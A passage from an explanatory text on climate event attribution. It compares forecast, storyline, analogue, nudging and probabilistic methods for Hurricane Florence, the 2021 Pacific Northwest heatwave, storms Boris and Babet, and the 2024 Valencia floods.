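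Reed and colleagues found a mistake in how they had set the sea temperatures. Their model simulates only the atmosphere, so they had to supply the sea surface temperature at the start and throughout the run. In the counterfactual forecasts, they set the starting temperature correctly but the temperature during the run incorrectly. This added 1 to 3 °C to the warming attributed to humans off North Carolina, so the two ensembles differed there by roughly 1.75 to 3.75 °C instead of 0.75 °C. Air can hold 7% more water vapour per degree of warming, so air that had fully adjusted to the warmer seas could hold about 13 to 29% more than air that had adjusted to the cooler ones.

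The team also had computing time for only ten runs of each kind, too few to give a defensible uncertainty range. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so ensembles about ten times as large have a range about a third as wide. Even without any other mistake, the team could easily have found with ten runs that warming reduced the rain by several per cent or increased it by 20%. Halving the range of ±4.6 percentage points would take nearly 400 runs of each kind.

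The forecast had not allowed for slight differences in the storm's track either. Suppose two simulated storms each drop 800 mm of rain where they come ashore and 200 mm at places 100 km away. If they come ashore at the same place, their average rainfall there is 800 mm. If they come ashore 100 km apart, the average at each landfall is only 500 mm, although the storms are equally wet. In the large ensembles, the storm came ashore within about 30 km of the actual landfall in 65 of the 100 runs with warming, but in only 34 of those without it. Comparing rainfall at that spot would therefore have exaggerated the effect of warming. Measuring the rain around each run's own landfall avoids this problem.

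Reed and colleagues did not calculate how much each cause contributed. The small ensemble cannot explain the whole overestimate, because 50% lies far outside the range for ten runs. The error in sea temperature probably accounts for much of the rest, since it at least doubled the difference between the two climates.

Before the announcement, the team checked the model and judged the runs fit for purpose because the simulated tracks agreed with the National Hurricane Center's official forecast. But a hurricane can follow much the same path over a sea that is far too cold, so this agreement is weak evidence that the counterfactual sea temperatures are right. After the storm, researchers can also compare the simulated rainfall with measurements, but only for the runs with warming.

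The quality of the forecast limits what the researchers can measure, even in the corrected study. In the first 48 hours around landfall, the runs with warming produced about 8% less total rain than actually fell. The shortfall was larger over 72 hours because the simulated storms moved differently from the real one after reaching land. The 4.9% therefore applies only to rain in the first 48 hours around landfall.

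### Speed and reliability

Masters still wanted more estimates issued before landfall, provided researchers presented them as experimental. He accepted that studies done after the event are more reliable, but by the time they appear, most people have stopped paying attention. He suggested using more than one model, and preferably two or more independent groups.

Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of rapid attribution, draws a different lesson in *How to be a smart consumer of climate*. He argues that researchers should register their methods in advance, publish every result, and use only models that reproduce past trends in the type of event they are studying. He says the 50% estimate should have raised immediate doubts because observations showed no increase in rain from hurricanes reaching the United States.

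His argument about trends counts more against a 50% increase in rainfall than against a 5% one. Few hurricanes strike the country each year and their rainfall varies greatly, so a 5% increase could easily go undetected in the records. Registration would have required the team to decide beforehand where and when to measure the rain. It would probably not have caught the wrong sea temperatures, because the team had planned to use the right ones.

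Waiting a few days removes some of the uncertainty. *How much did climate change make Hurricane Ian worse?* (Borenstein, 2022) reports an estimate that researchers issued immediately after the storm in September 2022. They compared Ian's peak rainfall rates with those in about 20 simulations of a world without climate change, and found that the real rates were at least 10% higher. They no longer had to predict Ian's path, but their estimate still depended on a modest number of simulations and on an estimate of how much warming to remove.

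### The storm as an assumption

Reed and colleagues warn that storyline statements are "incomplete assessments" of the effect of climate change, because they are conditional on the storm having formed. Their simulations began with Florence already a hurricane, under the large-scale winds of that week.

Holding those winds fixed could affect estimates of the rainfall as well as of the frequency of such storms. Florence caused so much flooding partly because it slowed near the coast. Other research had linked a general slowing of tropical cyclones to changes in circulation caused by warming. Reed and colleagues did not include such a change, and their storms moved at the same speed with and without warming. If warming did help to slow Florence, 4.9% understates warming's total effect on the rain.

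### Starting the forecast earlier

Researchers can relax the assumption that the weather is fixed by starting the forecasts earlier, which increases the lead time between the start of the forecast and the event. When forecasts start three days before the event, the weather pattern is largely settled, so the result is close to a storyline estimate. When they start several weeks before, the runs diverge, and only some produce anything like the event. Researchers can then count how many runs produce such an event with and without warming, which brings the method closer to the probabilistic approach.

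In *Forecast-based attribution of a winter heatwave within the limit of predictability*, Leach, Weisheimer and colleagues (2021) used forecasts to study the unusual warmth in Europe in February 2019, but estimated only the direct effect of carbon dioxide on it. In *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts*, Leach, Roberts and colleagues (2024) changed the ocean as well as the carbon dioxide in forecasts of the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021. They used the European Centre's operational model with lead times of 3, 7 and 11 days and about two months. Each ensemble had 51 runs, except those at 11 days, which had 251 to reduce random error.

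The model simulates the ocean and atmosphere together. At the start of the run, Leach and colleagues removed the estimated warming from the full depth of the ocean. They also adjusted its salt content to keep the density the same, so that the colder water would not set off artificial currents. The model then calculated sea temperatures for the rest of the run, so nobody had to supply them separately and the mistake in the Florence forecast could hardly occur.

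They also ran a "future" ensemble with the same amount of warming added, which provides the same check in the opposite direction. Half the difference between this ensemble and the one with warming removed gives a clearer estimate of the effect of past warming, because the contrast is twice as large.

But if only the ocean is changed, a short forecast understates the effect of warming, because the air and land start at their present temperatures and need time to cool. Leach and colleagues correct for this by scaling the result. Suppose that by the time of a heatwave, the world's land has cooled by 0.4 °C in the counterfactual run, a quarter of the 1.6 °C of human-caused warming over land. If the heatwave is 0.3 °C cooler in that run, they multiply by four and attribute 1.2 °C to warming. This also multiplies any random error by four. The scaling worked well for the heatwave they studied, but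 they caution that it may not work for events in which warming acts mainly through the winds.

Reed's team had avoided this delay by cooling the air as well as the sea at the start. But they subtracted an average change for September, which might not match the atmosphere on a particular day, and the model may respond to the mismatch. Thompson and colleagues note that altered starting conditions can make forecasts unstable or cause them to drift at first, and so recommend comparing results at several lead times.

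Researchers have since applied the method to storms. In *Event attribution of a midlatitude windstorm using ensemble weather forecasts* (2024), an Oxford-led team found that climate change had intensified Storm Eunice, which hit Britain in February 2022, and that the result was consistent across lead times. *The perfect storm*, a later study of the damage, estimates that the additional losses probably exceeded €1.6 billion. Once these forecasts begin, their winds can respond to warming more freely than in simulations tied to the observed winds. But the result still depends on the weather at the start, and leaves out any effect of warming on slower changes in the circulation, such as the North Atlantic Oscillation, which influences the paths of Atlantic storms.

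AI weather models can also produce such forecasts before an event. *AI-driven weather forecasts enable anticipated attribution of extreme events* (2024) describes a test on three events, including Storm Ciarán. The researchers averaged forecasts started one to four days ahead, with and without human influence on the climate. The model predicted the events, sometimes more than four or five days in advance, but generally underestimated their magnitude.

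Agreement between lead times can show that a result doesn't depend on one forecast's starting conditions, but it would not have exposed the error in Reed's sea temperatures if every forecast had shared it. An independent group with its own model, as Masters suggested, would have had a better chance of finding it. Leach and colleagues likewise list their use of a single model as a limitation.

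## The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021 and events too rare to count

The heatwave that Leach and colleagues re-forecast struck the northwestern United States and western Canada in late June 2021. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C on 29 June, 4.6 °C above the previous Canadian record, and a wildfire burned through it the next day. Heat killed an estimated 619 people in British Columbia and about 300 in Washington and Oregon. *The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021* also describes mass deaths of marine life, smaller harvests, and floods from rapidly melting snow and glaciers.

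In the region around Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, the average temperature on the hottest afternoon was 39.7 °C. The highest value in the previous 71 years was 34.0 °C. This is a problem for the probabilistic approach because the record contains no similar events to count.

### Estimating the chance of an event beyond the record

Researchers often have less than a century of observations from which to estimate the probability of an event much rarer than once a century. They fit a statistical distribution to the record and use its upper tail to extrapolate. For the temperature of the hottest day of each year, they usually use the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, because the maximum of a large number of values approximately follows it under fairly general conditions.

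Haufs, Bücher and Schröter (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution*, set out the mathematics. The probability that the hottest day of a year exceeds a temperature x is

p(x) = 1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ determines where the distribution lies on the temperature scale, the scale σ how much the years differ, and the shape ξ how quickly the probability falls in the tail. To represent warming, researchers let the location rise in proportion to the global temperature G:

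μ = μ₀ + α × G

They keep the scale and shape constant, so the whole distribution shifts towards higher temperatures without changing its form. After estimating these parameters from the record, they calculate p1 with G at its present value and p0 with G at its late-nineteenth-century value.

When ξ is negative, as it usually is for heat, the distribution has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ, and the probability of anything hotter is zero. Suppose that in an invented region, μ is now 32 °C, σ is 1.6 °C and ξ is −0.2. The limit is then 32 + 1.6/0.2, or 40 °C. If warming has raised μ by 2 °C, the limit used to be 38 °C. The table shows the risk ratio for this region at three temperatures.

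| Hottest day of the year above | p1 | p0 | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 °C | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 32 |
| 38.5 °C | 0.00023 | 0 | Infinite |
| 41 °C | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Warming has added 2 °C in every row, but the risk ratio depends on the threshold. It is infinite for a day above 38.5 °C, which is possible now but was impossible in the cooler climate. It is undefined for a day above 41 °C, which is impossible in both climates, because the ratio is then zero divided by zero.

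### A heatwave above the upper limit

If the invented region reached 41 °C anyway, the fitted distribution would be wrong. The same problem arose in the Pacific Northwest. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) used the method of World Weather Attribution, an international group that studies extreme events within days or weeks. They took the temperature of the hottest day of each year since 1950, averaged over the region, and fitted the distribution in three ways.

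They first left out the heatwave itself, as the group usually does, to avoid the bias that comes from choosing a case because it was extreme. The distribution fitted the years up to 2020 very well, with the hottest day of the year warming about twice as fast as the globe. But its upper limit in the climate of 2021 was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C, about 4 °C below the observed temperature.

They then repeated the fit, again without the 2021 value, but rejected any distribution with an upper limit below 39.7 °C. The shape parameter rose from about −0.4 to −0.2, and the distribution fitted the earlier years noticeably worse. Even then, the heatwave would occur less than once in 10,000 years.

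Finally, Philip and colleagues included 2021 in the fit, which gave a return period of about 1,000 years (lower bound 100) and a risk ratio of 390 (range 3.2 to infinity). They used this version, although they found none of the three fully satisfying. They argued that including the event caused only limited bias because they had drawn the region's boundaries by population and terrain, not by where the heat was most extreme.

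A once-in-1,000-years heatwave is less surprising when we count all the places where one could happen. The 2021 heatwave covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so there are roughly 60 areas of that size, and one of them should have a similar heatwave about every 15 years. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) makes the same adjustment for Hurricane Harvey, whose rainfall is expected about once in 800 years somewhere on the US Gulf Coast but less than once in 9,000 years at any one weather station. Counting all these areas makes chance a reasonable explanation for the 2021 heatwave, though it does not confirm the 1,000-year estimate.

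Philip and colleagues then analysed 21 sets of climate simulations. For each set, they used the temperature that the model reaches once in 1,000 years, which ranged from 30 to 43 °C, instead of the observed 39.7 °C. Nine of the 21 best estimates of the risk ratio were infinite, and the lowest was 1.9. The team replaced each infinite value with 10,000 so that they could average the estimates. They concluded that warming had made the heatwave at least 150 times as likely and about 2 °C hotter, and that it would have been "virtually impossible without human-caused climate change".

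Haufs and colleagues say that infinite risk ratios are a frequent problem in this group's studies. They propose averaging the parameters of the distributions and then calculating a single risk ratio, which makes an infinite result less likely. That would avoid the arbitrary 10,000, but the result would still depend on whether the distribution describes the event at all.

The estimate of 2 °C is more reliable than the factor of 150. Because the method shifts the distribution without changing its shape, the added heat is the same at every return period and does not depend directly on the shape of the tail. In the simulations it was always between 0.2 and 2.6 °C. But the method assumes that the rarest heat warms as fast as an ordinary year's hottest day. Philip and colleagues acknowledged that feedbacks such as dry soil might have amplified this heatwave in a way not seen in earlier ones. If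 so, this heatwave would belong to a different statistical population from the other years' hottest days, and they would not expect their method to work.

### The case against giving a risk ratio

Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, believe the heatwave does belong to a different population. Wehner was also an author of the study they criticise. They repeated the fit at individual US weather stations and found that most 2021 temperatures were above the upper limit there too. The distribution passed a standard test of fit when they left out 2021 and failed when they included it.

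They concluded that nobody should use this technique to say anything about the role of greenhouse gases in the heatwave. In their view, the fit shows only that such temperatures were virtually impossible in any weather experienced before, with or without global warming. They also doubted the evidence from global climate models, because it is unclear whether these models adequately simulate the weather that produced the heat.

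This is a strong objection to the figure of 150. The observations alone are compatible with a risk ratio of little more than 3, and the higher lower bound depends on the models and on an uncertain return period. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues say there is little reason to doubt that warming made the heatwave more likely, but they question whether anyone can calculate by how much.

They used a storyline method instead. They ran each of two regional weather models ten times with the observed weather at the start and at the edges of the region, then ten more times with an estimate of human-caused warming removed. Warming added an average of 0.98 °C over 27 to 30 June in one model and 0.78 °C in the other. They did not estimate probability, because every run began with the weather that led to the heatwave.

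### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the three studies. The probabilistic study's range is a 95% interval, whereas the forecast ranges cover only the middle two thirds of the estimates.

| Study | Method | Global warming removed | Added heat | Added heat per degree of global warming | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip and colleagues | Fitted distribution, observations and climate models | 1.2 °C | 2.0 °C (1.2 to 2.8) | 1.7 °C | At least 150 |
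| Leach and colleagues | Forecasts from three days to two months ahead | 1.25 °C | 1.3 °C (0.7 to 1.6) | 1.0 °C | 8 (2 to 50) |
| Bercos-Hickey and colleagues | Regional models with the observed weather | 0.8 °C | 0.8 to 1.0 °C | 1.0 to 1.2 °C | Not estimated |

The regional models gave the smallest figure mainly because the researchers removed less warming. They used the average human influence between 1995 and 2014, when the world was cooler than in 2021. If the added heat is proportional to global warming, removing 1.2 °C would have raised their estimate to between 1.2 and 1.5 °C. Thompson and colleagues consider the regional estimate consistent with the forecasts after accounting for the different baselines.

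The baseline does not explain why the probabilistic estimate is higher than both. That estimate may be higher partly because it averages over many kinds of hot weather, whereas the other two describe this heatwave. Warming usually dries the soil, which adds to the heat. But much of the southern part of the region was already in severe drought in June 2021. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues suggest that the soil would have been dry even in a cooler climate, so warming could add less heat by drying it.

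The forecasts and regional simulations may also have left in some of the warming. Leach and colleagues accept that their estimate, even after being scaled up, might have been higher if they had altered the soil as well as the ocean. The regional models suggest the difference would have been small. When Bercos-Hickey and colleagues made the soil wetter in the cooler climate, the heatwave cooled by only 0.10 °C (standard error 0.21 °C).

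The estimates of added heat are therefore not far apart, and the ranges overlap. The risk ratios differ much more, partly because of how each team represented the tail. Leach and colleagues assumed an exponential tail, which has no upper limit. In such a tail, each further degree reduces the probability by the same factor, so that

risk ratio = exp(added heat / s)

where s describes how slowly the tail falls. A ratio of 8 for 1.3 °C of added heat implies that s is about 0.63 °C. With the same tail, 2 °C of added heat would give a ratio of about 25. This is a rough calculation, because the 8 combines forecasts with different lead times, but it suggests that the larger estimate of added heat accounts for only part of the gap between 8 and 150. When the tail has an upper limit, the ratio grows without bound as the temperature approaches the limit of the cooler climate.

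Estimates of how often a heatwave like that of 2021 will recur differ enough to matter for planning. Philip and colleagues estimated that it would occur about every 5 to 10 years with 2 °C of global warming, which the world could reach in the 2040s, though they stressed the large uncertainty. Leach and colleagues estimated that the probability of such a heatwave doubles every 20 years, with a range of 10 to 50 years. At that rate, a heatwave expected once in 1,000 years in 2021 would still be expected only about once in 500 years in 2041.

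### Probabilities from conditional methods

A study that holds the weather fixed can still produce a probability if some other influence on the event can vary. The result is a conditional risk ratio, like the factor of 2 that Pall's team found for the Boulder rainfall. Its size depends on how much the researchers fix.

Forecasts of the 2021 heatwave made further ahead leave more of the weather free to vary. Leach and colleagues found that the risk ratio tended to fall towards a constant value as the lead time increased, and was 5 for the two-month forecasts, with a range from 2 to 9. When simulated temperatures vary more for other reasons, the same amount of added heat changes the odds less.

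The two-month result is the closest to an ordinary risk ratio, but it still depends on extrapolation. None of the 51 forecasts made at that range reached the observed temperature, so the researchers had to extend the tail of the distribution beyond anything they had simulated. The shorter forecasts have an advantage because some of them did reach it. Leach and colleagues consider a model that successfully predicted the heatwave more trustworthy than a distribution fitted to milder events with different causes.

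Several things had to coincide to produce the heat. A stream of moist air from the tropical Pacific, known as an atmospheric river, came ashore on 25 June. Its vapour released heat as it condensed, and the air then sank beneath an area of high pressure, where compression warmed it further. Forecasts did not reliably show the exceptional temperatures until about 21 June, once they correctly predicted the atmospheric river's path inland.

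The high pressure alone was not unusual enough to explain the heat. Philip and colleagues compared the pressure pattern of 28 June with the patterns on June and July days in earlier years. About 1% of those days resembled it closely, which is typical for a summer day with a block of this kind. A researcher who fixes only the pressure pattern therefore leaves much of what made the heatwave exceptional to chance, and needs a way to represent that chance.

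### The 2003 heatwave in other climates

In *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026) developed such a method and applied it to the European heatwave of 2003. They used 90 runs of one climate model to train a neural network to produce a map of European temperature, averaged over five days, from the pressure pattern over the North Atlantic and Europe and the level of global warming.

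The network also receives random numbers, so the same pattern and warming level give a different map each time. These differences represent influences other than the circulation, such as soil dryness. During training, the network's score improves when its maps are close to the climate model's temperatures but worsens when they are too similar to each other. This scoring favours maps that cover the full range of temperatures possible under one pressure pattern, instead of only the average.

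Loer and colleagues study an event by keeping its pressure pattern and changing the warming level. They produce 100 maps for each warming level, count how many reach the heatwave's temperature, and divide one count by the other to get the conditional risk ratio.

The pressure pattern is from 11 August 2003, and the temperatures are averages over an area centred on France. The later climates are projections for 2028 and 2053 from the same climate model.

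| Background climate | Five-day temperature | Chance of the heat, relative to 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | About 28.0 °C | 0.18 |
| 2003 | 29.3 °C | 1 |
| 2028 | 30.3 °C | 2.1 |
| 2053 | 32.1 °C | 3.2 |

The figure of 0.18 means that, given this circulation, the 1.3 °C of warming before 2003 made the heat 5.7 times as likely as in the pre-industrial climate. More than twice as much warming after 2003 multiplies its probability by only 3.2, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the heat is 3.2 times as likely in 2053 as in 2003, its probability in 2003 cannot have been more than 1/3.2, or 31%. Once a circulation nearly always brings such heat, further warming raises the temperature but barely changes the probability of the heat.

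The 5.7 is imprecise because so few pre-industrial maps reached the threshold. If at most about 31 of the 100 maps for 2003 reached it, then at most about five of the pre-industrial maps did, and a few more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. Loer and colleagues note that the uncertainty can be large for this reason.

They also tested the network on climate simulations that combined the winds of a warmer climate with pre-industrial greenhouse gases. Its typical error was 0.91 °C, little more than the 0.84 °C for simulations with warming, although its training data included no such combination. This is good evidence that the network can separate the effect of warming from that of the weather within this climate model. The test does not show whether the climate model itself responds correctly, and applying what the network learned from the model to the real circulation of 2003 introduces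 further errors.

Fixing the circulation makes the effect of warming much easier to detect. For a simulated hot spell over France in July 1997, Loer and colleagues found that the temperature difference between the two climates was 0.14 times the usual variation when they included every kind of weather, and 1.28 times when they fixed the pressure pattern. A conditional risk ratio can therefore be much larger than an unconditional one, even if warming adds the same amount of heat.

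The conditional ratio also omits any change in how often the circulation occurs. Loer and colleagues subtracted the average change in the pressure patterns from their training data so that the network would treat the circulation as independent of warming. Assuming such heat occurs only with this circulation, the full risk ratio for 2053 would be about 2.1 instead of 3.2 if the pattern of August 2003 became a third less common, and 4.8 if it became 50% more common.

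Nobody has a reliable estimate of that change. *Role of atmospheric resonance and land–atmosphere feedbacks* (Li, Mann and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the 2021 heatwave to resonance, in which large waves in the winds around the hemisphere grow unusually strong. It also reports that current climate models represent this process poorly. If warming makes resonance more or less frequent, a method that holds the circulation fixed will miss the change, and running more simulations with the same models may not reveal it either.

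## Several methods applied to storms Boris and Babet

The three studies of the Pacific Northwest heatwave used different methods and also removed different amounts of warming, which made their answers hard to compare. Storm Boris allows a closer comparison, because four teams soon estimated how warming had changed it. The storm formed near Genoa in September 2024, crossed Italy and stalled over central Europe. Riboldi, Noyelle and colleagues report in *Storm Boris (2024) in the current and future climate* (2026) that a broad region received two to five times its normal rainfall for all of September in five days. At least 24 people died and the floods directly affected almost two million, according to World Weather Attribution's *Climate change and high exposure increased costs and disruption to lives* (2024).

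### Analogues, pseudo-global warming and nudging

Circulation analogues are past days on which the pressure pattern resembled that of the event. Researchers search the weather record for them and compare the rain or temperature on recent analogue days with that on older ones. ClimaMeter studied Storm Adam in this way. If X is the rainfall and C the circulation, the result is a difference between two averages:

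change in X = E(X given C, later period) − E(X given C, earlier period)

Researchers can also count the analogues to see whether the pattern has become more common. Most use a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. With these data they can detect a change but not establish its cause, because natural variability also differs between the two periods. Thompson and colleagues add that the method assumes the circulation characterises the event. This assumption works for heat, but heavy rain also depends on where the moisture came from and on small-scale rising air. An exceptional event may also have few good analogues.

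The regional simulations of the 2021 heatwave used the pseudo-global-warming method. Researchers simulate the event in a regional weather model, then simulate it again after changing the temperature and humidity at the start and at the edges of the region to match the warming in climate models. Like other storyline methods, this cannot show whether the weather pattern has become more frequent. The result also depends on how much warming the researchers add or remove. They often shift the winds by an average amount too, which brings back some of the uncertainty about circulation.

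Researchers can instead use nudging, which means they keep pushing a climate model's winds towards the observed ones as the simulation runs. In spectral nudging, they push only the large-scale winds and leave smaller air movements free to respond. Van Garderen's team simulated the 2010 Russian heatwave with this method. Athanase, Sánchez-Benítez and colleagues used it for Boris in *How climate change intensified storm Boris' extreme rainfall, revealed by near-real-time storylines*. They nudged only winds on scales above about 1,000 km, and did not nudge the lowest three kilometres or so of the atmosphere.

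The nudged simulations included five runs in each of three climates: pre-industrial, present-day and 4 °C warmer than pre-industrial. Each run followed the observed winds from January 2017, so the sea and soil had years to adjust to the climate before the storm. This avoids the main weakness of short forecasts, in which parts of the climate system have no time to adjust. But nudging cannot show whether warming has changed the large-scale winds or how often such a storm occurs.

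### How much each method fixes

Thompson and colleagues place these methods on a continuous scale by how strongly they condition on the observed weather. The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest conditioning. A forecast's place on the scale depends on when it starts, because an earlier start fixes less of the weather.

| Method | What researchers hold fixed | What they vary | What they cannot learn |
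|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | The definition of the event class | The climate, including its circulation | How warming changed this particular storm |
| Analogues | An approximate pressure pattern | The period | The cause of a change, if they use only observations |
| Forecasts | The weather at the start | Sea, air and greenhouse gases | The effect of slower changes in circulation |
| Pseudo-global warming | The weather at the edges of a region | Temperature and humidity, sometimes average winds | Whether the pattern has become more frequent |
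| Spectral nudging | The large-scale winds throughout | The background climate | Whether those winds or their frequency have changed |

*Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024) gives a similar order. It ranks storyline simulations as the most narrowly conditioned, followed by analogues, then studies that fix only a single summary of the circulation, such as the pressure northwest of Scotland in the study of the English floods. The probabilistic approach comes last, though even probabilistic studies usually condition on something, such as global temperature or El Niño.

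Researchers can also adjust the conditioning within a method. If they keep fewer analogues, those that remain resemble the event more closely, but the average is less certain. With nudging, they can constrain more or less of the wind. *Sensitivity of Storm Boris rainfall intensification to wind nudging strength* (Sánchez Benítez, Athanase and Goessling, 2026) found that warming since pre-industrial times had increased the storm's rain by 7% with only the large-scale winds constrained, and by 4% with the winds imposed at every scale and height.

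The two versions agreed less in hotter climates. Rainfall rose steadily in both up to 3 °C of global warming. At 4 °C, it was still rising in the version with all the winds imposed, but in the version with only the large-scale winds constrained, it was about the same as today or slightly lower. The researchers do not know whether the freer winds responded realistically or whether the difference is an artefact of the method.

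### Five results for Storm Boris

Besides Athanase's team, the groups that studied Boris were World Weather Attribution, ClimaMeter and KNMI (the Dutch weather service). World Weather Attribution used both the probabilistic approach and analogues.

| Team and method | Rain or weather considered | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Weather Attribution, probabilistic | Wettest four days of the year, central Europe | A climate 1.3 °C cooler | About twice as likely, 7% wetter |
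| World Weather Attribution, analogues | Pressure pattern of 12–15 September | Trend from 1950 to 2024 | No clear change in frequency |
| ClimaMeter, analogues | 14–15 September | 1979–2001 and 2001–2023 | Up to 20% wetter |
| Athanase and colleagues, nudging | 12–16 September | A climate 1.3 °C cooler | 9% wetter |
| KNMI, pseudo-global warming | 14–15 September | A climate 1.5 °C cooler | 7.5% wetter |

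The probabilistic result is less certain than "twice as likely" suggests. In the full scientific report, Kimutai, Vautard and colleagues (2024) estimate a risk ratio of 1.69, with a 95% range from 0.88 to 3.48, which includes 1, or no change. They estimate a 6.5% increase in the amount of rain, with a range from 2.0% to 11.3%. As with the Elbe floods, both figures describe the same shift in rainfall, so the second is not independent evidence for the first.

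World Weather Attribution's two results are compatible because one is about the rain and the other is about the weather pattern. Under Shepherd's formula, if the pattern has not become more frequent, the whole risk ratio of 1.69 comes from heavier rain when the pattern occurs.

That conclusion assumes the analogues represent the storms that bring such rain, which is doubtful. Kimutai and colleagues searched the months from June to September for patterns whose correlation with the observed one exceeded a threshold. Even their strictest threshold, 0.8, could produce several matches in a single year, whereas they expect rain as heavy as Boris's only once in 100 to 300 years. Most of the matches must therefore have been much milder storms. Correlation also measures a pattern's shape, not its strength, so the number of matches could stay the same while the lows became deeper.

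ClimaMeter found deeper lows by comparing the intensity of similar storms in two periods, whereas Kimutai and colleagues counted how often similar patterns occurred. Thompson and colleagues point out that both findings can be correct. To match patterns, ClimaMeter used sea-level pressure, while World Weather Attribution used the height of a pressure surface about 5.5 km up, over a larger part of Europe.

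ClimaMeter's figure of 20% is the highest, although its baseline would be expected to give a smaller increase than the others. The world warmed by less than half a degree between its two periods, while the other teams removed 1.3 or 1.5 °C of warming. Its figure is higher partly because "up to 20%" describes the places where rainfall increased most, while the other percentages are for a whole region or event class. In the nudged simulations, for example, warming increased rainfall by only 9% across the region, but by up to 50 mm in the east of the affected area. No place in those simulations received much more than 200 mm, so 50 mm was about a quarter or more of the local total.

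ClimaMeter's estimate also includes the effect of the deeper lows, which nudging largely excludes. Natural variability may account for some of that deepening. The ClimaMeter team acknowledged finding few good analogues, which limits confidence in the result.

The other three estimates are close together but are measured slightly differently. KNMI removed 1.5 °C of warming. If rainfall increases in proportion to warming, removing 1.3 °C would have given an increase of about 6.5%. Athanase and colleagues express the 9% as a share of the rain in the present climate, which is an increase of 0.09/0.91, or about 10%, relative to the rain in the cooler climate. These corrections slightly widen the gap between the two estimates.

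Differences in region and duration probably matter less. World Weather Attribution and Athanase's team averaged the rain over nearly the same area, and World Weather Attribution reports that its results are not sensitive to the exact number of days. The remaining gap is too small to attribute to the choice of method, since members of Athanase's team got the 7% mentioned above instead of 9% when they repeated the experiment with similar nudging in the same model.

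### When the choice of method changes the sign

Riboldi and colleagues found both increases and decreases in the rain from Boris-like storms using a single climate model. They compared 1,050 simulated years of the 1990s climate with 1,050 simulated years of a climate 4.5 °C warmer, at the end of this century. From each set they took the 1,050 days on which the circulation high in the atmosphere most resembled Boris's. They kept only the days with a surface low near where Boris had been, which left about 200 days in each climate.

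When the researchers took analogues only from August to October, the storms brought less rain on average in the warmer climate, because the large-scale upward motion over Europe weakened. With analogues from any month, the storms brought more rain. Such storms became rarer at the end of summer and more common in cooler months, when conditions in the warmer climate resembled those of a present-day September. The researchers also compared the heaviest rainfall of each season and year, regardless of circulation, and found that it increased.

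The first analysis estimates what a September storm like Boris would bring in the 2090s, but someone designing flood defences needs to consider storms in every month. These simulations concern a future with strong warming, so they do not show that warming reduced the rain from Boris in 2024.

Storm Babet, which flooded parts of Britain and Ireland in October 2023, allows a comparison of methods for the present climate. Ermis, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of storyline attribution methods for a midlatitude cyclone*, applied analogues, pseudo-global warming, forecasts and a probabilistic method to the storm. In their 2026 account of the work, Ermis and colleagues report that some methods reproduced the observed weather better than others, which is why the choice of method can change the sign of an uncertain result.

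An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose extra moisture adds 5% to a storm's rain, but in a warmer climate the storm takes a slightly different track, which reduces the rain over one river basin by 8%. For that basin, a method that fixes the track gives a 5% increase, and one that lets it move gives a decrease of about 3%. If the moisture had added 30%, both methods would have given an increase. The track might have shifted because of warming or because one method reproduced the storm poorly, and the rainfall figures alone don't show which.

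The signal can still be clear for part of the same storm. *Climate Change Made the Extreme 2-Day Rainfall Event Associated with Flooding*, a probabilistic study of Babet's rain in southern Ireland, reports that two-day October rainfall this heavy has become more than twice as likely and about 13% more intense. The study reports high confidence because models and observations agree. Its event class covers only rain in that region, so the result does not apply to the storm's winds or its rain elsewhere.

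### How the assumed warming affects the answer

Even two storyline experiments with the same model and method can give different results if the researchers remove different patterns of warming. Insua-Costa, Lemus-Cánovas and colleagues tested this in *Structural warming biases distort extreme rainfall intensification estimates in event attribution* (2026), using the storm that killed more than 200 people around Valencia, Spain, in October 2024.

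They simulated the storm nine times under actual conditions, starting one to two days before the heaviest rain. They then ran counterfactual simulations. In each of 54 runs, they removed the warming simulated by one of six widely used climate models. In another nine, they removed the warming since 1940 shown in ERA5, the European Centre's reanalysis.

| Rain around Valencia on 29 October | Warming from climate models | Warming from the reanalysis |
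|---|---|---|
| Average over the region | 6% | 34% |
| Highest local total | 13% | 30% |

The percentages are the share of the actual rain that was due to warming. The models and the reanalysis agree closely on how much the world has warmed on average, but not on where it has warmed. Over land in the northern mid-latitudes, the models show less of the warming near the ground and more of it high in the atmosphere than the reanalysis does.

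Most water vapour is near the ground, so warming there adds more moisture. Warm air below cooler air rises more readily, which favours thunderstorms. The reanalysis also has a larger difference in warming between land and sea, which strengthened the winds about 5.5 km up by 13% in the simulations. The winds could respond because the researchers did not nudge them. Tighter conditioning would have suppressed part of the effect.

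Weather balloon measurements from Palma de Mallorca, about 250 km away, support the reanalysis and show the strongest warming in the lower atmosphere. This agreement is good evidence that the models' warming pattern is wrong in this region. It is weaker evidence that people caused all the warming in the reanalysis, because a local trend since 1940 can include natural variability.

Insua-Costa and colleagues argue that natural variability averages out over 85 years. To check, they calculated the average warming of the six climate models both as a trend since 1940 and as a difference from pre-industrial times, and the two results agreed closely. But averaging several models already removes much of their natural variability, so their agreement does not show that the single record of the real atmosphere is free of it. The model also simulated local rainfall peaks of just over 300 mm, whereas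 more than 700 mm fell in the wettest place.

A 6% share of the actual rain is also an increase of about 6% over the counterfactual rain, but a 34% share is an increase of 52%. Three other storyline studies of the Valencia storm found an increase of about 20% over the counterfactual rain. The 54 runs gave less than 10%, although the three studies took their warming from the same family of climate models. The remaining difference may come from the choice of models, the grid or the area over which the teams averaged the rain.

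### When agreement is independent support

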